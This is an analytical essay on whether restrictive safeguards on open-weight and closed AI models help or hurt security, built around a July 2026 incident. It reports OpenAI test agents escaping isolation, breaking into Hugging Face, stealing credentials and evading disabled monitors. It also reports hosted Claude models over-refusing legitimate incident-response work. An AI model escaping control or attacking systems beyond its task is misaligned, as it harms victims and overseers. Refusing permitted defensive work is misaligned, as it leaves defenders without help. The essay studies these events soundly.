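# Evidence from real deployments for and against restrictive safeguards in open-weight and closed AI models

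## What separates open-weight from closed models, and what do safeguards restrict?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website or a programming interface (API) for paying customers. Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, is closed, while the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai are open-weight. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" because open source traditionally includes the code and training data, which many developers who release weights don't share.

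A restrictive safeguard is any measure that stops or limits a use of a model, such as a refusal trained into the model, a filter on requests, a ban on an account, or a limit on who gets access. People disagree about whether such measures make people safer on balance, and both sides argue from real events. They most often cite the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing open models. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

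### One request, two routes

Suppose a security analyst finds an unfamiliar script on a company server and asks an AI model what it does.

On Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, the question first goes through a misuse classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. So the analyst can type a harmless question and still be blocked because the attached script is malicious. In the Claude apps, a request blocked on cybersecurity grounds normally passes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. API customers have to set up that fallback themselves; otherwise, the model stops when a request is blocked. Opus has its own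 safeguards and may block the request again.

How much a classifier blocks depends on the threshold its developer sets. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use (such as penetration testing, where professionals attack a client's systems with permission), low-risk dual use, and benign. Benign requests include log analysis, incident response and malware analysis, but the classifiers still block some of them because Anthropic added a "safety margin" that lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its previous models, accepting more over-refusal (the blocking of legitimate requests) so that fewer dangerous requests would get through.

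If the classifier lets the question through, the model itself may decline to answer. This is a trained refusal, a behaviour that the developer builds into the model's weights during training. A classifier can also cut off an answer midway.

The last safeguard is account monitoring, in which Anthropic's staff look for patterns of abuse and can suspend or ban users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. The total is not a count of would-be attackers, because Anthropic's listed grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported location and breaching the terms of service. An analyst whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked can apply for the company's Cyber Verification Program. Programmes like this, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions, are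 called trusted access.

If the analyst instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on the company's own machines, no provider screens the questions and answers, and there is no account to ban. The script and the logs also stay on those machines, which matters to a company during a break-in. The developer may have published filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them. That leaves the trained refusals, which the operator can also remove. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats refusals as removable in self-hosted open-weight models in general, however well they resist hostile prompts.

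Developers also cannot take back a model once they have released its weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to the closed GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

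Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and this protection holds up better than others once the model has been downloaded. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which such filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, along with one attempt on gpt-oss that did not work. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering also removes the ability for everyone, including legitimate users, and a trusted-access programme cannot restore it.

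### Openness and strictness are separate

Openness describes who holds a model's weights, while strictness describes what a given user can get the model to do. Either kind of model can be strict or lax, and real cases, or close approximations, exist for all four combinations.

| | Strict | Lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Claude Fable 5.2: available to all users, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Claude Mythos 5.2: the same underlying model, for vetted organisations |
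| **Open-weight** | GLM-5.3 in August 2026: selected security partners only, in controlled environments, before Z.ai released the weights | GLM-5.2, self-hosted: weights public since June 2026, and the operator can get round its refusals |

The top row is the cleanest comparison because both cells contain the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the pair as one model under two sets of restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the earlier Mythos as having "the safeguards lifted in some areas". "Lax" here refers only to what a user may ask, as Anthropic is strict about who can use Mythos.

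The GLM-5.3 entry is an imperfect fit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights over cybersecurity risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes the tiered access Z.ai set up. During the weeks of delay, GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model. Z.ai had released the weights by the end of September, which moved the model one cell to the right. An open-weight model can be strict only while people use it through somebody's service.

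Many people use open-weight models on servers run by someone else. Hall cites a Mozilla report in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026. Requests sent through a marketplace go to a model on a host's servers, and the host can filter and log them much as Anthropic does. Users can avoid such controls by running an open-weight model themselves, but that doesn't mean most of them do.

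Strictness also varies among one developer's closed models. Anthropic's Fable models divert a large share of dual-use biology questions to Opus 5, which the company considers less capable at long research tasks. Opus 5 does not divert any of these questions. A finding about "closed models" may therefore apply only to one setting on one product.

### Four claims that the debate runs together

The main camps differ over which restrictions to place on models, not just over whether to allow open weights. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many others signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open weights. Anthropic, which Axios calls the most prominent holdout in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models. Özcan and colleagues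 would open models in tiers as developers demonstrate that they are safe. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, would loosen restrictions on both kinds of model and monitor the closed ones.

Underneath these positions lie four factual claims, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for another.

Evidence that people blocked by a service gave up, or did less damage than they otherwise would have, would support the claim that safeguards on closed models prevent harm, while evidence that they finished the same job with another tool would count against it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, which is good evidence that monitoring catches people. But whether safeguards prevent harm depends more on what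 those people did next, which the developer can't see after banning them. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams watch and block them there. If so, the safeguards help only to the extent that the attackers' substitutes are worse.

Safeguards obstruct legitimate users, and few people deny this outright, but they disagree about how much. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, that restrictive models hamper incident response, and Anthropic concedes that its safety margin catches benign work. Records of defenders losing hours or abandoning tasks during real incidents would strengthen the case that the obstruction is serious. The case would weaken if verified professionals were rarely blocked, or if the fallback model usually answered well enough. Counting refusals settles little without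 measuring how much each one hindered the user's work.

The third claim is that releasing weights raises total harm. A crime committed with an open-weight model does not establish this, because the criminal might have managed with another tool and the same release might have helped to stop other crimes. Stronger evidence would be a rise in damage after the release of a strong model, traceable to that model and beyond what older tools allowed. A long period without such a rise, after the release of a model that people had called dangerous, would count against the claim.

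Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats this claim as a falsifiable prediction. He had written that more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of much change. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". In his follow-up of 30 October, he largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. It is hard to tell which side the wave supports, because a defender may have found and fixed a disclosed flaw before any attacker used it. Özcan and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That seems right for stronger future models, but it goes too far for a model already in circulation, because each uneventful month should lower the estimate of harm from that model, even if only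 slightly.

A final argument for releasing weights is that it helps defenders. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published argue that defenders need capabilities comparable to their attackers'. Evidence for this argument would include cases where defenders used an open-weight model to do something they could not have done in time with a closed one. The argument is weaker if trusted access to closed models serves defenders just as well, and there is some evidence that it can serve them well. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of an earlier Mythos model, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

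People often slip from here into the stronger claim that broad access helps defenders *more* than attackers. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, disputes this. He fears that capable models could make it quick to weaponise a virus, while developing a defence would still take years. One defender's success can't settle the stronger claim, because that requires comparing the gains on both sides.

All four claims could be true at once. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, hold both that GLM-5.3 adds significantly to what malicious actors can do and that it can benefit defenders. People who agreed on all four claims could still disagree about policy, because they might disagree about how large the effects are.

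### Evidence from use and evidence from tests

Deployment evidence, such as an intrusion, a threat report or a survey of running systems, shows what happened when people used models outside a laboratory. For open-weight models, Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* describes a joint study in which the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining thousands of open models running beyond the controls of the big platforms. Test evidence comes from researchers giving models prepared tasks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

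A tester can put the same request to two models and attribute the difference in responses to the models, but the test involves no real criminals and nobody gets hurt. In a deployment the stakes are real, but only some of the events come to light, and we can't observe what would have happened with a different model or safeguard. All four claims concern what happens in use, so tests provide only indirect evidence about them. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time with simple techniques, and never got past those on Claude models. This result concerns how easily an attacker could misuse GLM-5.3. We need incident records to learn how many attackers have done so and what damage they caused.

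## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, and how did each side use it?

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment, broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and took credentials and private data while looking for the answers to their test. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out long tasks on its own by running commands and using other software. Nobody had directed the agents to attack anyone.

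OpenAI had turned off or weakened most of the safeguards on the models that carried out the attack. The models that Hugging Face's security team first used to investigate had their safeguards on and refused much of the work. Critics of strict safeguards cite these refusals, while supporters cite the attack, and both can quote the companies' own documents.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company caught the break-in partly through language models that sort its security alerts. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. The IT firm noze summarized the company's later, fuller account in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). According to that summary, several monitoring tools picked up signs of the attack, but the signs did not form a single picture while it was under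 way. The agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access.

The team also had to reconstruct what the agents had done to learn which credentials they had touched and which alarming traces were only decoys. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's final tally of about 17,600 recovered actions, and the agents had encrypted much of what they sent. Hugging Face gave the log to AI models and, by its own estimate, finished in hours what would usually take days.

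Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. To analyse an attack, the team had to send the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. The company wrote that these safeguards, which it calls "guardrails", "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". So it ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It noted that this also kept the attacker data and the credentials in the logs within the company.

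Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. It also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. At that point, it didn't know whether the attacking agents were running on a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model.

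### Which models refused

Hugging Face named GLM-5.2 in its 16 July disclosure but not the models that had refused, and on 20 July *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) still referred to an unnamed American model. A week later the company published a detailed timeline. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), citing the timeline, reports that the team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (The Batch) names the same two models.

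The later wording is also milder. On 16 July the company wrote that using closed models "did not work", whereas "a large part" implies that Claude did some of the analysis. noze adds that the guardrails treated taking apart an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) as if it were launching one. Since Opus refused too, Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus would probably not have helped this team. Hugging Face did not say in the disclosure how many requests failed or how many hours it lost, which would show how serious the obstruction was.

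Some newspapers credited GLM-5.2 with more than Hugging Face did. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, writes that the model "helped contain" the attack (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai), and according to Forlini's first article, it also detected the attack. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says the model was used after the security team had contained the intrusion. Containment and investigation overlap, since a team that learns which credentials are missing can cut off more of the attacker's access. OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had already begun both with open-source models by the time the two companies' teams made contact. But Hugging Face is the better authority on its own response, and its disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only for the forensic analysis.

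### What OpenAI had switched off

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the attack. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the most a model can do, OpenAI runs this test without the classifiers that screen its public products, and it had also made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, carried out a smaller part.

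In late August OpenAI published a technical report, with a shorter account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The company had retroactively tried several of its production safeguards on the incident, or on tests resembling it.

| Safeguard | During the test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Reduced for hacking tasks | Some agents still declined to join the attack |
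| Misuse classifiers | Off | They would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers |
| The instructions and surrounding software used in public products | Absent | With them, the tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold |
| Review of risky actions by a second model | Off | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not running on this test | The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
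| Isolation from the internet | On | The agents got round it |

OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe", but its evidence for the classifiers supports a narrower claim. ExploitGym is a hacking exercise, so a classifier that looks for hacking should flag an honest attempt at it as readily as a break-in at another company. The finding suggests that OpenAI's classifiers would have stopped a customer who asked for this kind of work. It doesn't show whether they could have detected when the agents left the exercise and attacked a real target.

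The result for the second-model review is more relevant, because OpenAI ran that system on recorded runs from the incident itself. OpenAI also reported that its improved monitors would have caught the July behaviour, but it had used what it learned from the investigation to make them detect more behaviour of that kind. They may well be good monitors, but a fair test would use an incident that OpenAI had not tuned them on.

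A flag is also useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous AI behaviour, made an unpaid, independent assessment. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so the assessment does not test OpenAI's claims about them. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not set out to confirm it.

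They estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, so the case is weak evidence about how publicly sold models behave, even with reduced safeguards. They counted about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes one agent that stayed out because the hacking was "clearly unethical", but its refusal made little difference when hundreds of others were sharing tools and stolen credentials.

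### How people read the case

The first prominent commentary came before OpenAI's admission, so it covers only the defenders' side of the incident. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security", as Forlini reported on 20 July. He thought that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway only makes American companies less competitive. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also cited a developer's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

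This argument works well for log analysis, which does little for an attacker and which anyone can have GLM-5.2 do, but less well for tasks that attackers want done. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, and people who worry about open weights would dispute Sacks's claim that Chinese models handle such tasks "without issue". American developers had also been under official pressure to be strict. A month earlier, Forlini notes, the Trump administration had blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 after reports that someone had got past its hacking safeguards. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own hacking safeguards.

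Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, went further than his company's disclosure. He told Forlini that in the middle of an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", and that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He also claimed that open source is the fastest way to give every defender what attackers already have. That general claim needs more care than his account of the refusals, because his business depends on open models and he had opposed restrictions on them before. His interests are no reason to doubt the refusals, which fit Anthropic's own account of its safety margin.

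Delangue has also argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences, so the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. Papadatos doesn't dispute what happened to Hugging Face, but he doubts that other victims could respond as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face is unusual in having AI specialists on staff and the hardware to run a large model.

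The computer scientist Andrew Ng stressed the irony of the case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), written after OpenAI had come forward. In his account, a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed the defenders because of their guardrails, and an open model helped the defense succeed. He takes the case as a clear example of why open models "make cyber defense easier and thus increase safety". Ng doesn't oppose all guardrails. He thinks models should refuse to give detailed directions for hurting people and should refuse clearly criminal requests. Beyond that, he would focus on getting people to use models responsibly, as one would with a hammer.

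The irony depends on treating two meanings of "closed" as one. Ng is answering companies that present their closed models as safe because of strong guardrails, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were running without most of theirs. The attack reflects badly on OpenAI's internal testing but tells us little about closed models as customers get them. Ng's inference also leaves out what the same models do for attackers.

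The software developer Willison (2026) argues more narrowly that the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure their software. This claim is easier to defend because it can be true whether or not open weights are good for safety on balance.

Supporters of safeguards cite the attack itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) concludes that models can now carry out complex hacking operations, particularly when someone has removed the safeguards meant to restrict them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation too, since blaming missing safeguards reflects well on products that have them.

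Other commentators think model safeguards are beside the point. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under American computer crime law, and says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. noze blames ordinary configuration mistakes at Hugging Face for making the break-in serious. If noze is right, a routine security review might have limited the damage more than any change to a model's guardrails.

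### Changing one thing at a time

All these readings depend on claims about what would have happened if one thing had been different. One case can't establish what effect the same change would have elsewhere, but working through a few of these counterfactuals shows which part of each reading the facts support.

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the incident. If Hugging Face had already had such access, a hosted model would probably have analysed the logs, which is ordinary defensive work. The team would have needed access from the provider it was using, or would have had to change providers, because membership of OpenAI's programme does not affect refusals by Claude. Either way, the strict defaults would have stayed in place for everyone else. The complaint made by Sacks and Ng would then be only that vetting came too late. That is still a serious complaint,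 because Hugging Face is among the best-known companies in AI, and if it wasn't on OpenAI's list when it needed to be, a regional hospital is unlikely to be on it either.

If OpenAI had left its classifiers on, there would probably have been no attack, even with nothing changed at Hugging Face. In OpenAI's public products, the classifiers stop dangerous hacking tasks from reaching the model. ExploitGym consists of such tasks, so the classifiers would have blocked much of the test. But then the test would not have produced a useful measurement, which OpenAI needs to decide how strong its safeguards should be. It is therefore not quite fair to criticize OpenAI for turning the classifiers off. It is much fairer to criticize it for not using monitoring, which could have run in the background without spoiling the test. OpenAI seems to agree, since it now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning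 whenever it trains or tests models of this strength with access to tools.

The same change also matters for a criminal who pays for GPT-5.6 Sol and asks it to break into a company. OpenAI's retrospective results suggest that the classifiers would catch the attempt. But the agents in July faced no classifiers, so the incident provides no evidence about how well the classifiers hold up against a criminal, who would try to evade them.

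Without an open-weight model, the attack would most likely have ended at the same time, because the security team did not use GLM-5.2 to cut off the agents, as far as the record shows. The investigation would have been slower, perhaps taking days instead of hours by Hugging Face's comparison, although noze reports that reconstructing so many actions by hand was not practical at all. The team might also have found another hosted model that would do the work, or pressed a provider for emergency access.

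Those extra days could have been damaging. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the team found after using GLM-5.2 to decode the agents' traffic. A company may leave a stolen credential working until it learns of the theft. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. But the company had also begun to replace secrets more widely as a precaution, which it could have done without any analysis. GLM-5.2 made the clean-up faster and more complete, but it's hard to tell from the published accounts how much damage that prevented.

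In the last hypothetical change, Hugging Face has an open-weight model with refusals as strict as Claude's. Even on the company's own machines, that model could have refused to read the attack commands. The team would then have had to remove the refusals, which it had the skills to do, or find another model during an emergency. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention having to alter GLM-5.2, and SaferAI's result suggests that it wouldn't have needed to. GLM-5.2 was useful that week because it was both permissive and open. Delangue's phrase about not asking permission fits the openness, since a team that has the weights can override the developer's restrictions. Sacks's argument is about permissiveness, which American companies could offer immediately on closed models.

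### Fewer refusals and credentials kept in-house

Hugging Face listed two advantages of GLM-5.2, which commentators tend to combine into a single argument for open models. The advantages have different causes, and a company can have one without the other.

| Set-up | Does the model analyse the logs? | Do the credentials stay in-house? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, ordinary access | It refuses a large part | No |
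| Hosted model, trusted access | Probably | No |
| Self-hosted model with strict refusals | Perhaps only after someone removes the refusals | Yes |
| Self-hosted GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes |

The benefit of keeping credentials in-house is unrelated to guardrails. Hugging Face would have gained it by running a model on its own servers even if Claude had answered every question, and loosening Claude's safeguards could not have provided it. Ng is careful to present it as a further advantage. It does not support Sacks's competitiveness argument, because a more permissive American model would still have received the logs on somebody else's servers.

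The benefit of not sending the logs to an outside provider depends on timing. Once the company has cancelled a credential, sharing it carries little risk. The risk is greatest in the first hours, when the logs hold working credentials and nobody has a complete list of them. The team couldn't have deleted most of these secrets before sending the logs, because they were inside traffic it hadn't decoded yet. Other material, such as private data that the agents had copied, stays sensitive for longer.

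However, running a large model in-house is expensive. Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needs less memory, and had the machines and engineers to set it up during the incident. A company without them would have to send its logs to someone else's servers whichever model it chose, so trusted access to a hosted model may be a more practical protection against refusals.

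## What can a single case prove?

In a statement for OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Clem Delangue wrote that the incident "proves a point we've long believed", namely that no company working in secret will solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI. Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, called it "a clear example" of how open models make defence easier. A programmer who blogs as antirez predicted from it that the first serious AI incident will very likely happen inside a leading AI company. All three base a general claim on one event. How well the event supports each claim depends on whether the claim is about what can happen, how often it happens, or what causes it.

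### Possibility, frequency and cause

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, compares this use of a case to an "existence proof" in mathematics. The July 2026 case showed that safeguards on hosted models sometimes block real defenders, and that AI agents can break into a company with no human directing them. SANS, which trains security professionals, reports that the attack ran without human direction for about four days and repeats a description of it as the first publicly documented case of its kind.

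A single case can also refute a claim that contains "never" or "always", provided the facts are reliable. The July case refutes the claim that only open-weight models would carry out serious attacks, but not the claim that closed models are safe with their public safeguards on, because OpenAI had turned most of those off. People often respond to a counterexample by changing "never" to "rarely", which is reasonable, but showing that something is rare requires evidence of how often it happens.

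A single case can establish only a minimum for how often a problem occurs. If security teams used AI in 500 incident responses in a year and safeguards are known to have blocked one of them, the rate for that year was at least 0.2% and possibly much higher.

A single case can contribute more to causal claims, which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, because it can reveal a mechanism. At Hugging Face, a classifier blocked real attack commands that responders had submitted, judging the content without knowing who had sent it. The same could happen to any responder who submits similar material through an ordinary account, so it has probably happened to other teams. How many, and how much it hindered them, is unknown.

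antirez's forecast is also most persuasive as a claim about a mechanism. AI companies handle their strongest models before anyone else does, and they sometimes test them with reduced safeguards, so an accident during testing is a plausible route to disaster. To call that route "very likely" to come first, one would have to compare it with the other routes, and one incident can't supply the comparison.

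### The way a case comes to light

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Multiplying the odds of the first hypothesis against the second before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

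Suppose safeguards block the defenders in either 2% or 20% of AI-assisted incident responses (both rates are invented). A researcher picks one response at random and finds that safeguards blocked the defenders. This result is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 91%.

Now suppose the researcher read about a blocked team in the news instead of picking a team at random. If every such case reaches the news, the researcher learns only that at least one of the 500 teams was blocked. The probability of that is 1 − 0.98^500, or more than 0.9999, under the lower rate, and even closer to 1 under the higher rate. The ratio of the two probabilities is almost exactly 1, so the story should barely change the odds.

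| What the researcher learns | Probability if the rate is 2% | Probability if the rate is 20% | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random response, blocked | 2% | 20% | The higher, 10 times |
| At least one blocked response in the year | Over 99.99% | Almost 100% | Neither |
| At least one news story, if 1 in 100 blocked cases reaches the news | 9.5% | 63% | The higher, 6.6 times |
| Twenty random responses, none blocked | 67% | 1.2% | The lower, 58 times |

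When few blocked cases come to light, as in the row with the rare news stories, hearing of one favours the higher rate. But nobody knows what share comes to light. A 20% rate with one blocked case in 100 reported and a 2% rate with one in ten reported would both produce an average of one story a year, so the Hugging Face story fits both equally well. The problem gets worse when people compare many incidents that came to light in different ways.

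As the last row shows, just twenty responses chosen at random would distinguish these two rates far better than the most famous case in the field.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Researchers can also learn more from a single case by choosing it well. The political scientist Harry Eckstein, whose work Levy summarises, proposed judging a case by how likely a theory was to succeed in it. If a theory succeeds in a "least-likely" case, where it seemed bound to fail, confidence in it should rise a lot. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the song: if I can make it there, I can make it anywhere. If a theory fails in a "most-likely" case, where it seemed bound to succeed, confidence in it should fall just as much. Success in an easy case or failure in a hard one should make little difference to confidence in the theory.

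Levy's example is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. A nuclear crisis looked like an easy case for the theory that governments act as single, rational decision-makers, but much of the evidence contradicted it. This was stronger evidence against the theory than the same findings about a routine budget would have been.

Hugging Face is about as easy a test as one could find for the claim that open-weight models help defenders, because it has both expertise and hardware. A hospital with two IT staff that used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in would be much stronger evidence. If the hospital failed because it lacked suitable hardware, that would show a limit on who benefits, but not whether open models help the teams that can run them. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 1997) makes the same point about least-likely cases in general, that a theory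 may still hold where the conditions it needs are present even if it fails where they are missing.

Hugging Face is harder to classify as a test of whether safeguards obstruct defenders, but it is an easy case for the critics of safeguards because refusals were likely. The classifiers judged content, and the content looked highly malicious, with large volumes of attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that controlled the attack. It might have been a hard case if the classifiers had considered who was asking, since one might expect providers to accommodate such a well-known company. A responder who asks about one suspicious email might never be refused.

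Hugging Face's prominence matters more for trusted access, which depends on who is asking. If OpenAI's programme missed a company that prominent, it has probably missed many less prominent defenders too. That inference is fair, and stronger than the slogan that closed models attack and open ones defend.

The other half of that slogan, "closed attacks", also rests on an easy case, because OpenAI had reduced the refusals of highly capable models and set them a hacking test. The security company Sophos notes the irony that people had predicted the opposite, with open-weight models attacking and closed ones defending. This result doesn't deserve the extra weight that a surprising result normally would, because the prediction was mainly about which tools criminals would choose, and no criminal chose the models in July.

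The slogan came out of the July case, so that case can't be used to test it. Levy warns against testing a hypothesis on the case that suggested it, and says a single case is a useful test only if the researcher specifies in advance what evidence would count against the theory. Supporters of the slogan would have to do that before they know which models were involved in the next major intrusion.

Political scientists disagree about the method. Rohlfing reports that Beach and Pedersen argue that classifying cases as easy or hard makes no sense in the study of mechanisms. There is at least some reason for caution, because a mechanism that works in an unlikely case may not be the one at work elsewhere.

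### Tracing causes inside one case

Critics of small samples object that a single case has too many possible causes and too few observations to choose between them. The contrast between Claude and GLM-5.2 has this problem. One model refused the work and the other did it. John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" draws causal conclusions from such pairs, but only if they are alike in every relevant respect except one. These two models differed in who held the weights, where they ran, who had developed them and how strict they were, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

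The psychologist Donald Campbell helped make this objection famous in the 1960s but withdrew it in 1975. He had come to think that a theory makes many predictions about a single case, and that a researcher can check each of them. This method is called process tracing, and it usually relies on evidence about the order of events and people's reasons for acting. It can show what caused an outcome at one company, such as Hugging Face, but even a thousand observations from that company can't show whether the same thing would happen at others.

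In Van Evera's terms, a prediction is certain if the evidence must appear when the theory is true, and unique if no other explanation would produce that evidence. A "hoop test" checks a prediction that is certain but not unique, such as that a murder suspect was in the state that day. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but being there doesn't make him guilty. A "smoking-gun test" checks a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is very probably guilty, though most murderers are never seen with one.

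The table applies his four tests to the claim that refusals made Hugging Face's team switch to GLM-5.2.

| Test | Evidence to look for | If it turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The team tried hosted models before GLM-5.2 | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | A log in which a hosted model refuses a request and GLM-5.2 then answers it | Strong support | Slightly weaker |
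| Doubly decisive | A full record of the discussion in which the team chose GLM-5.2 and gave its reasons | Settles the claim if refusals were the reason | The claim fails if the record gives other reasons |
| Straw in the wind | Signs that the refusals surprised the team | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker |

The claim that safeguards led Hugging Face to use an open model passes the hoop test, because the company says it tried the hosted models first. Its statement that the safeguards limited its choice of models "in a way we did not anticipate" is straw-in-the-wind evidence. A company that builds its business on open models might have turned to one anyway, so a log of its attempts with the hosted models would be valuable. Even without one, the claim is fairly well supported.

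The tests can be expressed as likelihood ratios. If hoop evidence appears 99% of the time when a claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false, finding it only roughly doubles the odds that the claim is true, while failing to find it divides them by 50. For a smoking gun, the figures might be 20% and 0.4%, so finding it multiplies the odds by 50, while failing to find it lowers them by only about a fifth.

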